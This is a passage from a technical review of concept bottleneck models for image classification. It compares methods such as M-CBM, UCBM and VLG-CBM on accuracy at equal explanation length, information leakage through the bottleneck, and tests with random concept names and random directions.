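|---|---|---|
| UCBM, DN-CBM | the discovered direction or unit | a misleading explanation, but the same prediction |
| M-CBM | a detector trained on labels for the name | a detector for a different concept |
| PCBM-ReD | the amount of the phrase's text vector in the image | a different vector, so different scores |

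If the unit really responded to safety equipment, an M-CBM that names it "motorcycle racing" loses information about helmets and padding in every other sport, unless another unit supplies it. But a person can look at a photograph and say what the "motorcycle racing" score should be. The method of Schrodi and colleagues keeps the information about safety equipment, but can only show the user nine pictures to explain what the unit detects.

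The reference grid of strongly activating images given to GPT-4.1 may bring its labels somewhat closer to what the unit responds to. But when De Santis and colleagues deliberately put wrong pictures into such grids, the labels still mostly followed the name. Training the class layer on the original classifier's predictions would be another partial remedy. The M-CBM would then reproduce more of the original's mistakes, though through detectors that the original never had.

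### When the labeller is consistently wrong

The case for new detectors assumes that the labels match the names. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied what happens when they don't. They call a detector faithful if it predicts the true concept labels as well as possible on the images of the task, so "faithful" here means faithful to the concept's meaning, not to the original classifier.

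Some labelling errors do little harm. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that a detector trained on imperfect labels is still the best one for the true labels if the average of

(given label − true label) × feature

is zero for every feature of the backbone. Take four photographs for which a "water" feature has the values 1, 1, 0 and 0. Suppose the labeller adds a boat that isn't there to the first and misses a real one in the second. The errors are +1 and −1, and the average is zero. If it adds a boat to both, the average is one half, and the detector learns to treat water as evidence of a boat.

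They tested this on Elements, a set of artificial pictures of coloured and textured shapes whose true concepts are known. The Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM methods trained the detectors. A class layer trained on the detectors' scores got at least 99% of the classes right in every case. The researchers then replaced it with a fixed rule that computes the class from what the concepts are supposed to mean:

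| Source of the concept labels | Concepts correct | Classes correct with the fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| True labels, 25% flipped at random | 98% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 54% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 4% |

Guessing would get about 3% of the classes right. Grounding DINO often missed concepts that were present, which Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute to its training on natural photographs. It probably still scored 85% because each shape has only a few of the concepts, so "absent" is usually the right answer.

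Schmalwasser and colleagues did not test M-CBM, and GPT-4.1 may make fewer or different mistakes than these labellers, especially on ordinary photographs. But its mistakes are unlikely to be random. If it labelled every dark seabird as having a hooked beak, the new detector would learn the same error. The check on test images would not expose this error, because GPT-4.1 labels those images too.

The detectors trained on randomly flipped labels were right about 98% of the concepts, yet their directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.02 with the directions that Schmalwasser and colleagues used as ground truth. A relearned detector can thus measure the right concept while pointing almost at a right angle to the direction that represents it in the backbone, so even an accurate detector may reveal little about the original network.

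## Accuracy on birds and everyday images at equal explanation length

Schrodi and colleagues measured 74.4% accuracy for Label-free CBM on the CUB bird photographs, while De Santis and colleagues measured 58.1%. Both groups used a list of just over 200 concepts and a ResNet-18 that is about 76.7% accurate without a bottleneck. The main difference is that De Santis and colleagues allowed only about five concepts per explanation, while Schrodi and colleagues ran the method's original code, which allows more. A CBM's accuracy therefore means little without the length of its explanations.

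High accuracy can also be weak evidence that a CBM's concepts are meaningful. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) replaced the concept list with 2,500 random strings such as "hboxpfschan", and in another test with words from Wikipedia's page on Roman law. The CBM still classified more than 85% of images correctly on 100 of ImageNet's classes.

The detectors and the last layer were both linear, so the bottleneck was only a change of basis. When there are more strings than neurons in the backbone, the last layer can reproduce almost any linear classifier on the features, whatever the strings are. Tapli and colleagues therefore put a ReLU inside the concept detectors. Accuracy with random strings then fell by about 25 points, to roughly 60%, still far above the 1% expected from guessing.

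Another remedy is to limit how many concepts can contribute to a class. A last layer that can use only five of 2,500 meaningless scores for each class is much less able to reproduce the original classifier.

### Two ways to count concepts

Srivastava and colleagues introduced the number of effective concepts (NEC) with VLG-CBM. It is the average number of nonzero weights per class:

NEC = (number of nonzero weights in the last layer) / (number of classes)

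On CUB, an NEC of 5 leaves M-CBM with 1,000 of its 55,600 weights. To compare CBMs, researchers train each last layer with different sparsity penalties and pick the versions with the same NEC.

NEC is strict when there are few classes. With three classes, an NEC of 5 allows at most 15 concepts for the whole dataset. De Santis and colleagues object that some classes need more concepts than any one picture does. ImageNet's pineapple class, for example, includes both peeled pineapples and pineapples growing in a field. An explanation of one photograph needs concepts for only one of these, but NEC counts the weights for both.

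They therefore propose the number of contributing concepts (NCC), which depends on the image. For image i, class r and concept k, the absolute contribution is

u = |concept score × weight|

Sort these contributions from largest to smallest and add them up until they reach a share τ of the total. If κ(i, r) is the number of concepts this takes, then

NCC_τ = (1/(N·C)) × the sum of κ(i, r) over all N images and C classes

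De Santis and colleagues set τ to 0.95. Their explanation of the great grey shrike shows how the count works:

| Concept | Contribution | Running total | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| black mask across eyes | 4.64 | 4.64 | 54.5% |
| gray body with white underparts | 1.75 | 6.39 | 75.0% |
| white wingbars on gray wings | 1.60 | 7.99 | 93.8% |
| dark cap with pale cheek | 0.30 | 8.29 | 97.3% |
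| light gray body, black wings | 0.23 | 8.52 | 100% |

Three concepts fall just short of 95%, so the count is four. With τ = 0.9 it would be three. This calculation treats the other 273 contributions as zero because the published explanation gives only their sum, which rounds to zero. Positive and negative contributions can cancel in that sum. NCC uses absolute values to prevent this, so the true count could be higher.

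The same photograph also has a count for each of the other 199 species, and NCC averages them all. An NCC of 5 therefore doesn't guarantee that the explanation for the predicted species has about five concepts.

If τ is 1, every nonzero weight counts (as long as no concept score is exactly zero), and NCC equals NEC. At a τ of 0.95, accuracy is still similar under the two measures. M-CBM gets 73.7% of the birds right at an NCC of 5 and 72.5% at an NEC of 5. On ImageNet the figures are 72.2% and 71.2%. NCC is the looser measure, so the ImageNet model uses 2,572 of its 2,648 concepts at an NCC of 5, compared with 2,343 at an NEC of 5.

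Neither measure accounts for how detailed a concept's name is. For a photograph of a wedding, M-CBM's top concept was "bride in white wedding dress holding bouquet", while Label-free CBM's was "a wedding". Each counts as one concept, but the first describes a person, her clothes and what she is carrying. Five detailed concepts can contain more information than five short ones, and they take longer to read.

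### Five concepts, and more than five

De Santis and colleagues compared M-CBM with three earlier methods at an NCC of 5, and also averaged each method's accuracy over NCC levels of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. They ran VLG-CBM's object detector on every image for every concept, because its usual labels reveal the class. This was too slow for ImageNet.

| Model | CUB, NCC = 5 | CUB, average of six levels | ImageNet, NCC = 5 | ImageNet, average of six levels |
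|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box model | 76.67% | | 76.15% | |
| M-CBM | 73.70% | 74.18% | 72.18% | 73.64% |
| VLG-CBM, every concept in every image | 69.12% | 72.25% | not run | not run |
| Label-free CBM | 58.08% | 71.09% | 62.20% | 69.08% |
| DN-CBM, CLIP vision transformer | 48.12% | 66.19% | 60.23% | 69.98% |
| DN-CBM, CLIP ResNet-50 | 38.21% | 48.98% | 46.71% | 57.24% |

With five concepts, M-CBM is about three points less accurate than the black-box model on birds and four points less accurate on ImageNet. The next-best method trails M-CBM by 4.6 points on birds and 10 points on ImageNet.

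The gaps shrink quickly when more concepts are allowed. The six-level average includes the result at 5, which hides how much they shrink. One can remove it by multiplying the average by six, subtracting the result at 5 and dividing by five. This gives the average accuracy for NCC levels from 10 to 30:

| Model | CUB, NCC 10–30 | ImageNet, NCC 10–30 |
|---|---|---|
| M-CBM | 74.3% | 73.9% |
| VLG-CBM, every concept in every image | 72.9% | not run |
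| Label-free CBM | 73.7% | 70.5% |
| DN-CBM, CLIP vision transformer | 69.8% | 71.9% |

As explanations get longer, M-CBM's lead over Label-free CBM falls from 15.6 points to 0.6 on birds, and from 10 to 3.5 on ImageNet. Most of its advantage is therefore in short explanations, which matter because few people will read thirty reasons for one prediction. On birds, the concepts listed by a language model did almost as well as the discovered ones once explanations could be somewhat longer, so the results don't show that the list lacked necessary concepts. Longer explanations also let through more information that the concept names don't describe, so part of the narrowing may have little to do with what the concepts mean.

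### UCBM on birds, objects and scenes

UCBM, which uses the discovered directions themselves as its bottleneck, also comes close to its black-box model. Schrodi and colleagues give these accuracies in the published version of their paper:

| Model | ImageNet | CUB | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box model | 80.9% | 76.7% | 53.7% |
| UCBM without a selector | 79.8% | 75.2% | 52.4% |
| UCBM with TopK selector | 79.3% | 75.0% | 51.2% |
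| VLG-CBM | 78.8% | 75.4% | 51.7% |
| Label-free CBM | 78.1% | 74.4% | 50.7% |
| Post-hoc CBM with human bird attributes | | 60.1% | |

UCBM, VLG-CBM and Label-free CBM differ in accuracy by at most about a point. VLG-CBM, here with its usual labels, is slightly more accurate than the TopK version of UCBM on birds and scenes. However, their explanations differ in length. On birds, VLG-CBM has about 660 concepts that affect at least one class score for a typical photograph, compared with 64 for UCBM.

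Schrodi and colleagues therefore varied the number of active concepts and plotted it against accuracy. On ImageNet and Places365, at least one version of UCBM was more accurate than each competing method while using fewer active concepts. On birds, VLG-CBM remained slightly more accurate.

Scenes need longer explanations than birds or objects, possibly because a scene such as a kitchen or a junkyard contains more relevant things. UCBM with the TopK selector needs about five concepts to cover 95% of the contributions to the predicted class on birds and on ImageNet, but 25 on Places365.

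With five concepts on birds, UCBM is slightly more accurate than M-CBM (75.0% versus 73.7%), and the two started from equally accurate ResNet-18 models. The concept counts aren't quite comparable, because UCBM counts only concepts for the predicted species, while NCC averages over all species. Still, these results give no sign that accuracy depends on M-CBM's new detectors, which are meant to make the scores match the names.

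The ImageNet results cannot be compared this way because Schrodi and colleagues used a better-trained ResNet-50, with an accuracy of 80.9% instead of 76.2%. The accuracy lost by adding a bottleneck also depends on the backbone. UCBM lost 1.6 points with this ResNet-50, 3.1 with a vision transformer and 4.1 with Inception, an older network.

### The labeller changed too

M-CBM uses GPT-4.1 to label its training images, while VLG-CBM uses the object detector Grounding DINO and Label-free CBM uses CLIP. Because the labellers differ as well as the concepts, M-CBM's results alone don't show that discovered concepts are better than written ones.

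The version of M-CBM that uses InternVL3.5 instead of GPT-4.1 helps to separate the two causes, because it starts from the same discovered features.

On ImageNet, accuracy with five concepts fell from 72.18% to 56.76% in the InternVL3.5 version, below both Label-free CBM and DN-CBM. This 15-point drop is larger than M-CBM's original 10-point lead over Label-free CBM. Discovered features are evidently not enough for high accuracy if their names and labels are poor. The loss was much smaller at NCC levels from 10 to 30. By the same calculation as above, the InternVL3.5 version averaged 71.2%, slightly more than Label-free CBM's 70.5%.

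With five concepts, the InternVL3.5 version was 71.40% accurate on birds, compared with 73.70% for the GPT-4.1 version and 69.12% for VLG-CBM. With 10 to 30 concepts, it was slightly more accurate than the GPT-4.1 version, at 74.5% against 74.3%.

Species accuracy barely moved when InternVL3.5 replaced GPT-4.1 as M-CBM's labeller, even though the concept detectors became much worse. De Santis and colleagues measured how often a detector scores an image labelled as having the concept above one labelled as lacking it, where guessing gives 50%. On birds, M-CBM's detectors averaged 90% with GPT-4.1 and 74% with InternVL3.5, compared with 62% for VLG-CBM with Grounding DINO. Changing the labeller therefore removed more than half of M-CBM's advantage over VLG-CBM on this test. De Santis and colleagues suggest that birds may be easier to classify from leaked information than ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

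GPT-4.1's labels are also imperfect. When De Santis and colleagues had it label CUB's human attributes in 25 photographs at a time, it agreed with the crowdworkers on 69% of the labels. Agreement rose to 74% when it labeled one photograph at a time. The crowdworkers' labels are noisy, which probably explains some of the remaining disagreement.

A fairer test would have GPT-4.1 label images for a written list of concepts, using the same backbone, and then compare accuracies at the same NCC. De Santis and colleagues did not run this test. They use a unit's activations to choose which images to label, but a written concept has no unit, so the images would have to be chosen another way, such as with CLIP.

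### The backbone changed as well

De Santis and colleagues think DN-CBM may do poorly because a few generic CLIP concepts are not enough to identify a class. Another possible reason is that CLIP's features separate the bird species less well. DN-CBM works only with CLIP, whereas the other models in the bird comparison used a ResNet-18 already trained to recognise the 200 species.

Tapli and colleagues measured how much these choices matter by combining four backbones with four vision-language models on the 100 ImageNet classes. The backbone supplies the features, and the vision-language model supplies the concept scores that the detectors learn to reproduce.

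| Backbone | No bottleneck | CLIP | SAIL | FLAIR | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.3% | 89.2% | 85.6% | 87.0% | 90.1% |
| DINOv2 | 92.7% | 92.2% | 89.3% | 89.7% | 91.7% |
| Franca | 94.1% | 93.7% | 88.4% | 90.1% | 93.7% |
| Perception Encoder | 96.6% | 95.8% | 93.6% | 93.8% | 96.1% |

Changing the backbone moves accuracy by six to eight points, and changing the vision-language model moves it by three to five. Many of the differences between concept sources are no larger, so they could be due to the models used. Tapli and colleagues' comparison with Label-free CBM on CIFAR-100, 92.5% against 65.1%, has the same problem, because they used Perception Encoder and the 65.1% comes from an older paper with a weaker backbone.

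*Concepts from Representations* includes a comparison in which every model uses CLIP's ResNet-50. Its results on birds are:

| Model | Source of the concepts | CUB accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on the features | none | 72.1% |
| PCBM-ReD | phrases for discovered features | 72.0% |
| DN-CBM | discovered features | 68.4% |
| VLG-CBM | language model | 66.0% |
| Original CBM | human attributes | 65.1% |
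| Label-free CBM | language model | 62.4% |

DN-CBM is six points ahead of Label-free CBM in this table, although it was ten or more points behind in the five-concept test on birds. This supports discovered concepts, but the comparison does not hold explanation length fixed. CDM, which selects from a predefined set of phrases, reached 72.3%, so a written vocabulary did as well here as the discovered one.

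### Few comparisons with human concepts

Language models wrote the concept lists for both Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM. De Santis and colleagues did not include a CBM with human-labelled concepts, even though CUB has them, so their results provide little evidence about whether discovered concepts are better than an expert's.

Schrodi and colleagues compared UCBM with Post-hoc CBM, using directions learned from the 112 human bird attributes for the latter. Post-hoc CBM was about 15 points less accurate. This isn't strong evidence against human concepts, because UCBM had 200 concepts, chosen because they rebuild the backbone's features well, while Post-hoc CBM used a backbone that had never been trained on the human attributes.

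Training the whole network on the attributes gives a very different result. Saralajew and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 jointly on the same 112 attributes and the species, and it identified species with 72.6% accuracy. So much of the gap in the UCBM comparison seems to come from keeping the backbone fixed rather than from who chose the concepts.

Neither 60% nor 73% shows how well the attributes alone can identify a bird. Saralajew and colleagues also gave three kinds of classifier the attributes that crowdworkers had marked in each photograph, without the image itself. The best, a small neural network, identified only 37.5% of the birds. This is not a strict upper limit, because the marks contain errors and a model can detect finer differences than "present" or "absent". But even Post-hoc CBM does far better than 37.5%, so its concept scores probably carry information beyond the attributes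 they are named after. Saralajew and colleagues warn against reading much into differences in CUB accuracy, and their warning applies to most of the bird results above.

### Changing only the source of the concepts

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of human, machine-written and discovered concepts that uses the same backbone, the same labeller and equally long explanations. Two broad comparisons from late 2026 leave the question open.

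CBM-Bench tests both CBMs trained on human labels and CBMs with discovered concepts. But Alshami and colleagues measure partly different properties for the two groups, and their main summary shows the first group on CUB and the second on Pascal-Part, so readers can't compare the two sets of scores directly.

*AnyBottle* compares a CBM built from its discovered concepts with four other CBMs. Because their backbones differ, it measures how far each CBM's accuracy falls below that of a black-box model on the same backbone. By this measure, its CBM matches or beats the other four on all five of the paper's everyday-image datasets, usually with far fewer concepts. Four of these datasets are small selections of ImageNet classes and the fifth contains flowers, so the results do not cover CUB or the full ImageNet.

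How a method selects concepts matters as well as where they come from. *AnyBottle* normally adds the concept that best explains where the bottleneck still disagrees with the black-box model. When it picked concepts at random from the same pool, it needed 231 on average instead of 145, and its shortfall grew from 0.4 points to 2.1. So two CBMs with the same kind of discovered concepts can differ by more than UCBM and Label-free CBM do on ImageNet.

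*Concepts from Representations* provides the closest thing to a direct test, a comparison in which phrases for discovered features outperformed phrases from a language model or WordNet. CLIP's text network scored all the phrases, so differences in labelling can't explain the result.

The phrases also came from different sources. A language model wrote those for the discovered features from descriptions of training images, while the rival phrases came from general knowledge. The advantage might therefore come from basing the phrases on training images rather than from the backbone's features.

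But that would not explain why accuracy fell with phrases from a different image encoder, since those phrases were also derived from images. This is the best evidence so far that concepts work better when they match what the backbone has learned. The evidence is average accuracy over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CUB, and the alternatives did not include a list written by bird experts.

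## Whether the bottleneck lets unnamed information through

A concept score can carry more information than whether the concept is present. Barn swallows and tree swallows both have blue backs, but suppose the "blue back" detector gives every barn swallow a score of 0.9 and every tree swallow 0.7, both of which correctly indicate a blue back. Suppose also that the model's class score for barn swallow is 5 times the concept score, while its class score for tree swallow is always 4. A barn swallow photograph then scores 4.5 for barn swallow and 4 for tree swallow, and a tree swallow photograph scores 3.5 and 4. The model separates the two species perfectly using a concept they share, and its explanation for "barn swallow" is "blue back".

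Small differences like this are hard to avoid, because each detector works on a feature vector that also describes the rest of the bird. A direction chosen for blue backs will usually also point slightly along the directions for tails and throats. A single score reveals little about the tail, but the last layer can add and subtract hundreds of scores so that the information about blue backs cancels out and the information about tails remains.

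Accurate detectors do not prevent leakage. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained one set of detectors on the true concept labels of Elements, their dataset of artificial images of coloured shapes, and these detectors made no mistakes on the task's images. The class layer trained on the detectors' scores still used leaked information. It scored 0.56 on a leakage measure that is zero by definition for a fixed rule based on the concepts' meanings.

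### Rebuilding the features from random directions

A bottleneck with as many independent directions as the backbone has neurons is only a change of basis. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that far fewer directions can reproduce the original classifier if the features of real images occupy only a small part of the space.

In the earlier three-photograph example, every feature vector is a combination of (2, 1, 0) for a forked tail and (0, 1, 2) for a white throat. All of them therefore lie on a plane, even though the space has three dimensions. Now choose two arbitrary directions, (1, 1, −1) and (0, 1, 1), and call them "pizza" and "candle". Their scores look meaningless, but two simple sums recover the tail and the throat:

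| Photograph | Features | pizza | candle | 0.3 × pizza + 0.1 × candle | 0.3 × candle − 0.1 × pizza |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| forked tail only | (2, 1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| white throat only | (0, 1, 2) | −1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| both | (2, 2, 2) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the original classifier scores the barn swallow as 3 × tail − 2 × throat, and this score also equals 1.1 × pizza − 0.3 × candle. A CBM whose two concepts are pizza and candle then makes the same predictions as the original classifier once training finds those two weights.

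The general version works the same way. Let the features lie in an m-dimensional subspace, and let the columns of a matrix U be m directions that span it. An image's features are then a = Uz, where z lists m amounts. The K random directions form the rows of a matrix P, so the concept scores are s = Pa = (PU)z. If K is at least m, the features can almost certainly be recovered exactly as

a = U(PU)⁺s

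where (PU)⁺, the pseudoinverse of PU, is a matrix that undoes the multiplication by PU. Applying the original last layer to the recovered features gives the original predictions.

The proof rests on three assumptions:

- The features lie exactly in a flat subspace.
- The original last layer is linear, as it is in most image classifiers.
- Any function applied to the scores can be undone.

A ReLU breaks the third assumption, which may be why it lowered accuracy in Tapli and colleagues' test with random strings.

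The first assumption is the weakest. Experiments suggest that real features lie near a surface with few dimensions, but the surface may be curved. For curved surfaces, Schmalwasser and colleagues use a version of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem about how well random projections preserve the distances between points. The number of random directions needed grows linearly with m but only logarithmically with the number of neurons, and it is larger for strongly curved surfaces. Recovering features that lie near a curved surface may take a nonlinear classifier, so the theorem is less informative about CBMs, whose last layer is usually linear.

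An experiment on CIFAR-100 shows that, in practice, a linear layer is enough to use unnamed information that passes through the bottleneck. Schmalwasser and colleagues drew random directions in the feature space of CLIP's ResNet-50, froze them, and trained only a linear last layer on the scores along those directions. As they added directions, accuracy approached that of the model without a bottleneck, and a linear decoder rebuilt the original features with less error.

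They then compared these models with Post-hoc CBM, Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM, using concepts from ConceptNet, Broden (a collection of labelled images) and a language model. The CBMs with real concepts were only slightly more accurate than those with the same number of random directions. The results on birds, CIFAR-10 and Elements were similar.

Random directions are a stricter test than random strings because they involve no words or labels. Tapli and colleagues had a vision-language model score each string, and it might have linked some of them to something visible.

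The result shows that accuracy cannot distinguish the other models' concepts from random directions when the last layer can use many scores at once. The concepts may still be meaningful, since good detectors would also classify well. The comparison matched the number of concepts in the bottleneck, not the number in each explanation. In the example, recognizing the barn swallow requires both "pizza" and "candle". In an m-dimensional subspace, recognizing a class generally takes m random scores, more than a short explanation can include.

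### "Bird pizza" and other random names

De Santis and colleagues ran a test that does control the length of explanations. They replaced every concept name for the CUB birds with "bird" plus a random English word, as in "bird pizza". Including "bird" made the labelling model more likely to find the concept in at least some photographs. They then labelled the images and trained the detectors as usual.

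With VLG-CBM's usual labels, models with random names and models with real names did equally well, nearly matching the black-box model's accuracy at an NCC of about 1.5, or only one or two concepts per explanation.

The reason is that VLG-CBM searches for a concept only in photographs of the classes that list it. If only the barn swallow's list contains "bird pizza", every other species gets the label 0:

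| Photograph | Label when only barn swallows are searched | Label when all photographs are searched |
|---|---|---|
| barn swallow, box found | 1 | 1 |
| barn swallow, no box found | 0 | 0 |
| orange oriole, box would be found | 0 | 1 |
| crow, no box would be found | 0 | 0 |

A detector trained on the middle column learns to recognise barn swallows. The last layer can then identify the species from that one score, so limiting the number of concepts does not stop the leakage. De Santis and colleagues call this version of VLG-CBM "effectively a black-box".

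When Grounding DINO searched every photograph for every concept, accuracy fell substantially with both real and random names. Accuracy also rose again with the length of the explanations, as expected if each concept provided only part of the information needed for the answer. At low NCC, accuracy was slightly higher with real names than with random ones.

That lead is small, and the explanation for one photograph of a great grey shrike suggests why. The largest contributions came from the absence of "red shoulders", "stocky body" and "large black spider". Hardly any photographs in a bird dataset would show a large black spider, so differences in the spider score between birds must reflect something else.

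The random version of M-CBM was about as accurate as the random version of VLG-CBM with all photographs searched. M-CBM with its real names was more accurate than its random version at an NCC of 3 to 5, but the two were similar from an NCC of about 10 upwards.

M-CBM's accuracy with ten or more concepts is therefore no evidence that its bird concepts mean anything. Its near-tie with Label-free CBM at that length is likewise no evidence that the concepts a language model wrote are meaningful. The five-concept results are more informative because names make a difference there.

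Even at low NCC, random names did far better than guessing, probably in part because GPT-4.1 still has to label photographs as showing "bird pizza" or not. If it tends to apply the name to round, orange birds, its labels follow a real visual difference that the detector can learn. A few dozen arbitrary but consistent distinctions can separate many species. The random version may also have kept some information from the discovered features. De Santis and colleagues removed the reference pictures that usually accompany each name, but otherwise followed their normal procedure, in which the SAE units determine which photographs receive labels.

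They conclude that controlling NCC is "still not enough to eliminate leakage". They suggest that more bottleneck layers might make it harder for information to pass through, but did not test this.

### Random directions with few active concepts

UCBM's concepts have no names to replace, so Schrodi and colleagues replaced its discovered directions with random ones. They then varied k, the number of concepts that the TopK selector keeps for each image, on ImageNet, CUB and the Places365 scenes. The random directions did well only when k was large, while the discovered ones stayed accurate at much smaller k. They conclude that the selector "effectively controls information leakage".

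The test shows that UCBM's accuracy with few active concepts does not come from rebuilding the features out of arbitrary numbers. But the discovered directions had an advantage unrelated to their meaning, because CRAFT chooses directions from which it can rebuild the features. Such directions would probably beat random ones at low k even if nobody could tell what they stood for. Directions that each detected one bird species would do even better.

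The limit is also fairly loose in the finished models. UCBM keeps 162 concepts for a scene. On ImageNet it keeps 42 of 3,000, which allows more than 10⁹⁴ different sets of active concepts. CBM-Bench found that yes-or-no scores reduce leakage, but even with such scores, the choice of active concepts could identify far more than ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

### Training each score to carry only its concept

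*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to how CBMs are trained. The usual loss rewards a score for predicting its concept and does not penalise anything else the score contains. In the worst case, a score could encode the whole image without increasing the loss. In statistical terms, the score must be sufficient for the concept, but it need not be minimal, that is, free of all other information.

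Their remedy, the Minimal CBM, adds a penalty for information that the concept label does not explain. If C is the concept, Z its score and X the image, the aim is to bring

I(Z; X | C)

down to zero. This is the information the score gives about the image once the concept is known. With the distributions they assume, the penalty becomes a squared distance between the score and a value that depends only on the label. For a yes-or-no concept, that value is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent.

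In the swallow example, the penalty would pull the "blue back" scores of both species towards 3, so the gap that separated them would shrink. Training also adds random noise to each score, which makes any small gap that remains less useful. The whole loss is

class loss + β × concept loss + γ × penalty

and a larger γ enforces a stricter bottleneck.

To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues left some known attributes out of the concept list and checked how much the scores revealed about them. They trained one small network to predict a left-out attribute from the true concepts alone, and another to predict it from the true concepts plus the model's internal scores. The difference shows how much the scores add. They express it as a share of the total uncertainty about the attribute, so 0% means the scores reveal nothing extra and 100% means they reveal everything.

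They used two datasets of simple objects, MPI3D and Shapes3D, where the task is to recognise an object's shape, and three of ordinary photographs. AwA2 contains animals. The table compares an ordinary CBM with the Minimal CBM at its largest γ:

| Dataset | Left-out information, black-box model | Left-out information, CBM | Left-out information, Minimal CBM | Accuracy, CBM | Accuracy, Minimal CBM |
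|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 35.0% | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 45.5% | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.8% | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.5% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The two datasets of simple objects show how much accuracy can come from leakage. Their concepts contain little information about an object's shape, yet the ordinary CBM recognised almost every shape. Once the penalty removed the extra information, accuracy on MPI3D fell from 99.9% to 24.9%. Two other designs, which classify from yes-or-no concepts, also got about 24%. Almudévar and colleagues do not consider the lower accuracy a defect, because the listed concepts alone do not allow higher accuracy.

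Scores can also contain information that is useless for the task. The orientation of a Shapes3D scene is unrelated to the object's shape, so training doesn't reward keeping it. The ordinary CBM's scores still removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about orientation, while the Minimal CBM's scores removed none, even at the smallest γ.

The remedy does much less on ordinary photographs. On CIFAR-10, whose concepts came from GPT-3, almost all the left-out information remained even at the largest γ. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal is difficult when images vary a lot. The low figures for birds are hard to interpret because even the black-box model scored only 3.8%. The concepts came from 12 groups of bird attributes and the left-out information from the other 15, so the concepts may already determine most of the left-out information.

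The penalty barely affected concept accuracy, which fell on birds from 96.3% to 95.8% at the largest γ. With the smallest γ, species accuracy was 78.3%, slightly higher than the ordinary CBM's, but the left-out information fell only from 3.8% to 3.4%. Choosing γ is difficult in practice because nobody has labels for the information that a real concept list leaves out. Almudévar and colleagues suggest using measures that need only the scores and the concept labels. Two of these measures tracked the leakage well across their models.

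The Minimal CBM's penalty needs a label for each concept, so it cannot be used with UCBM or DN-CBM as they stand. M-CBM has labels, but it trains only linear detectors on frozen features, while the Minimal CBM trains the network that produces the scores. A linear detector can give every blue-backed bird the same score only if the features already allow it, so the penalty would probably remove less unnamed information from M-CBM.

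### Leakage when the concept has no prior meaning

The usual definitions of leakage assume that a concept has a true value. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, compare how much the true concept c and the predicted concept ĉ each reveal about the class y:

leakage = max(0, (I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)) / H(y))

H(y) is the uncertainty about the class before seeing the true concept or the score. If a dataset is half barn swallows and half tree swallows, H(y) is 1 bit. Both species have blue backs, so the true concept provides 0 bits of information about which species a bird is. The scores of 0.9 and 0.7 distinguish the two species completely, which provides 1 bit. The leakage is (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the highest possible value.

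A second measure compares pairs of concepts. It is above zero if the scores for "forked tail" and "blue back" share more information than the true labels do. Moreau and colleagues calculated both measures for a CBM that sorts news articles using their text and photographs. Concepts that leaked more about the class also tended to share more unintended information with other concepts, and the concepts the model predicted worst leaked the most about the class. As another remedy for leakage, they add the square of the first measure, without the cut-off at zero, to the training loss.

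Neither measure applies directly to a discovered direction, because the direction has no true value to compare with its score. Using the score itself as the true value would always make the leakage zero, even for a direction that encoded the whole class. De Santis and colleagues similarly write that measuring leakage "is not trivial" for CBMs that learn their concepts automatically.

For a discovered feature, leakage therefore depends on the description people are given. Suppose an SAE unit is active only for the white throats of tree swallows. If it is named "white throat", it leaks, because many species have white throats and the score identifies one of them. Renaming it "throat of a tree swallow" removes the leakage without changing the model or its predictions. The new name is more accurate, but it makes the explanation circular.

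Giving a unit a better name can remove leakage from UCBM or DN-CBM without retraining, while removing it from an ordinary CBM requires a different detector. A better name can also show that the unit was never a useful concept.

M-CBM restores a standard for comparison by having GPT-4.1 label each named concept as present or absent. Leakage could be calculated against those labels, but the result would be only as accurate as the labels. Moreau and colleagues face the same problem because their "true" concept values are similarity scores from CLIP and a text model. If CLIP rated blue backs higher on barn swallows than on tree swallows, the measured leakage of a detector that copied those ratings would be zero.

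Correcting a prediction by editing a concept's score is risky if the score carries information beyond the concept's name. Koh and colleagues stress that a correction changes a concept's value inside the model, not in reality. For example, if the "blue back" score also encodes the species, raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 to mark a bluer back would change the prediction from tree swallow to barn swallow.

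The comparisons with random directions and random words need no true labels, so they work for discovered concepts as well as written ones. They can show that a bottleneck is more accurate than a meaningless one of the same size, but not how much of a particular score is explained by its name.

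## Whether each feature is one concept and its name fits

Suppose an SAE unit is named "forked tail". It may also respond to telephone wires, so its score mixes two concepts. It may disappear when researchers retrain the SAE, so the explanation depends on a random starting point. Or it may respond to every long tail, forked or not, so its name is wrong. These faults can occur independently, and researchers test for them separately.

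### How alike are the pictures a unit responds to?

In the second half of CBM-Bench, Alshami and colleagues tested five models that learn their concepts without human labels. They used CUB, PartImageNet and Pascal-Part. DN-CBM, CFM and MSAE take their concepts from an SAE, which in MSAE is a Matryoshka SAE. D-CBM cuts pictures into segments and groups similar ones, and SALF-CBM trains its detectors on CLIP's scores for marked regions of a picture.

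Their coherence score measures whether a concept highlights similar things in different pictures. For each picture, they compute a heat map for the concept and average the features of DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network, over the highlighted region to get one vector. The score is the average cosine similarity between these vectors over all pairs of pictures in which the concept is active.

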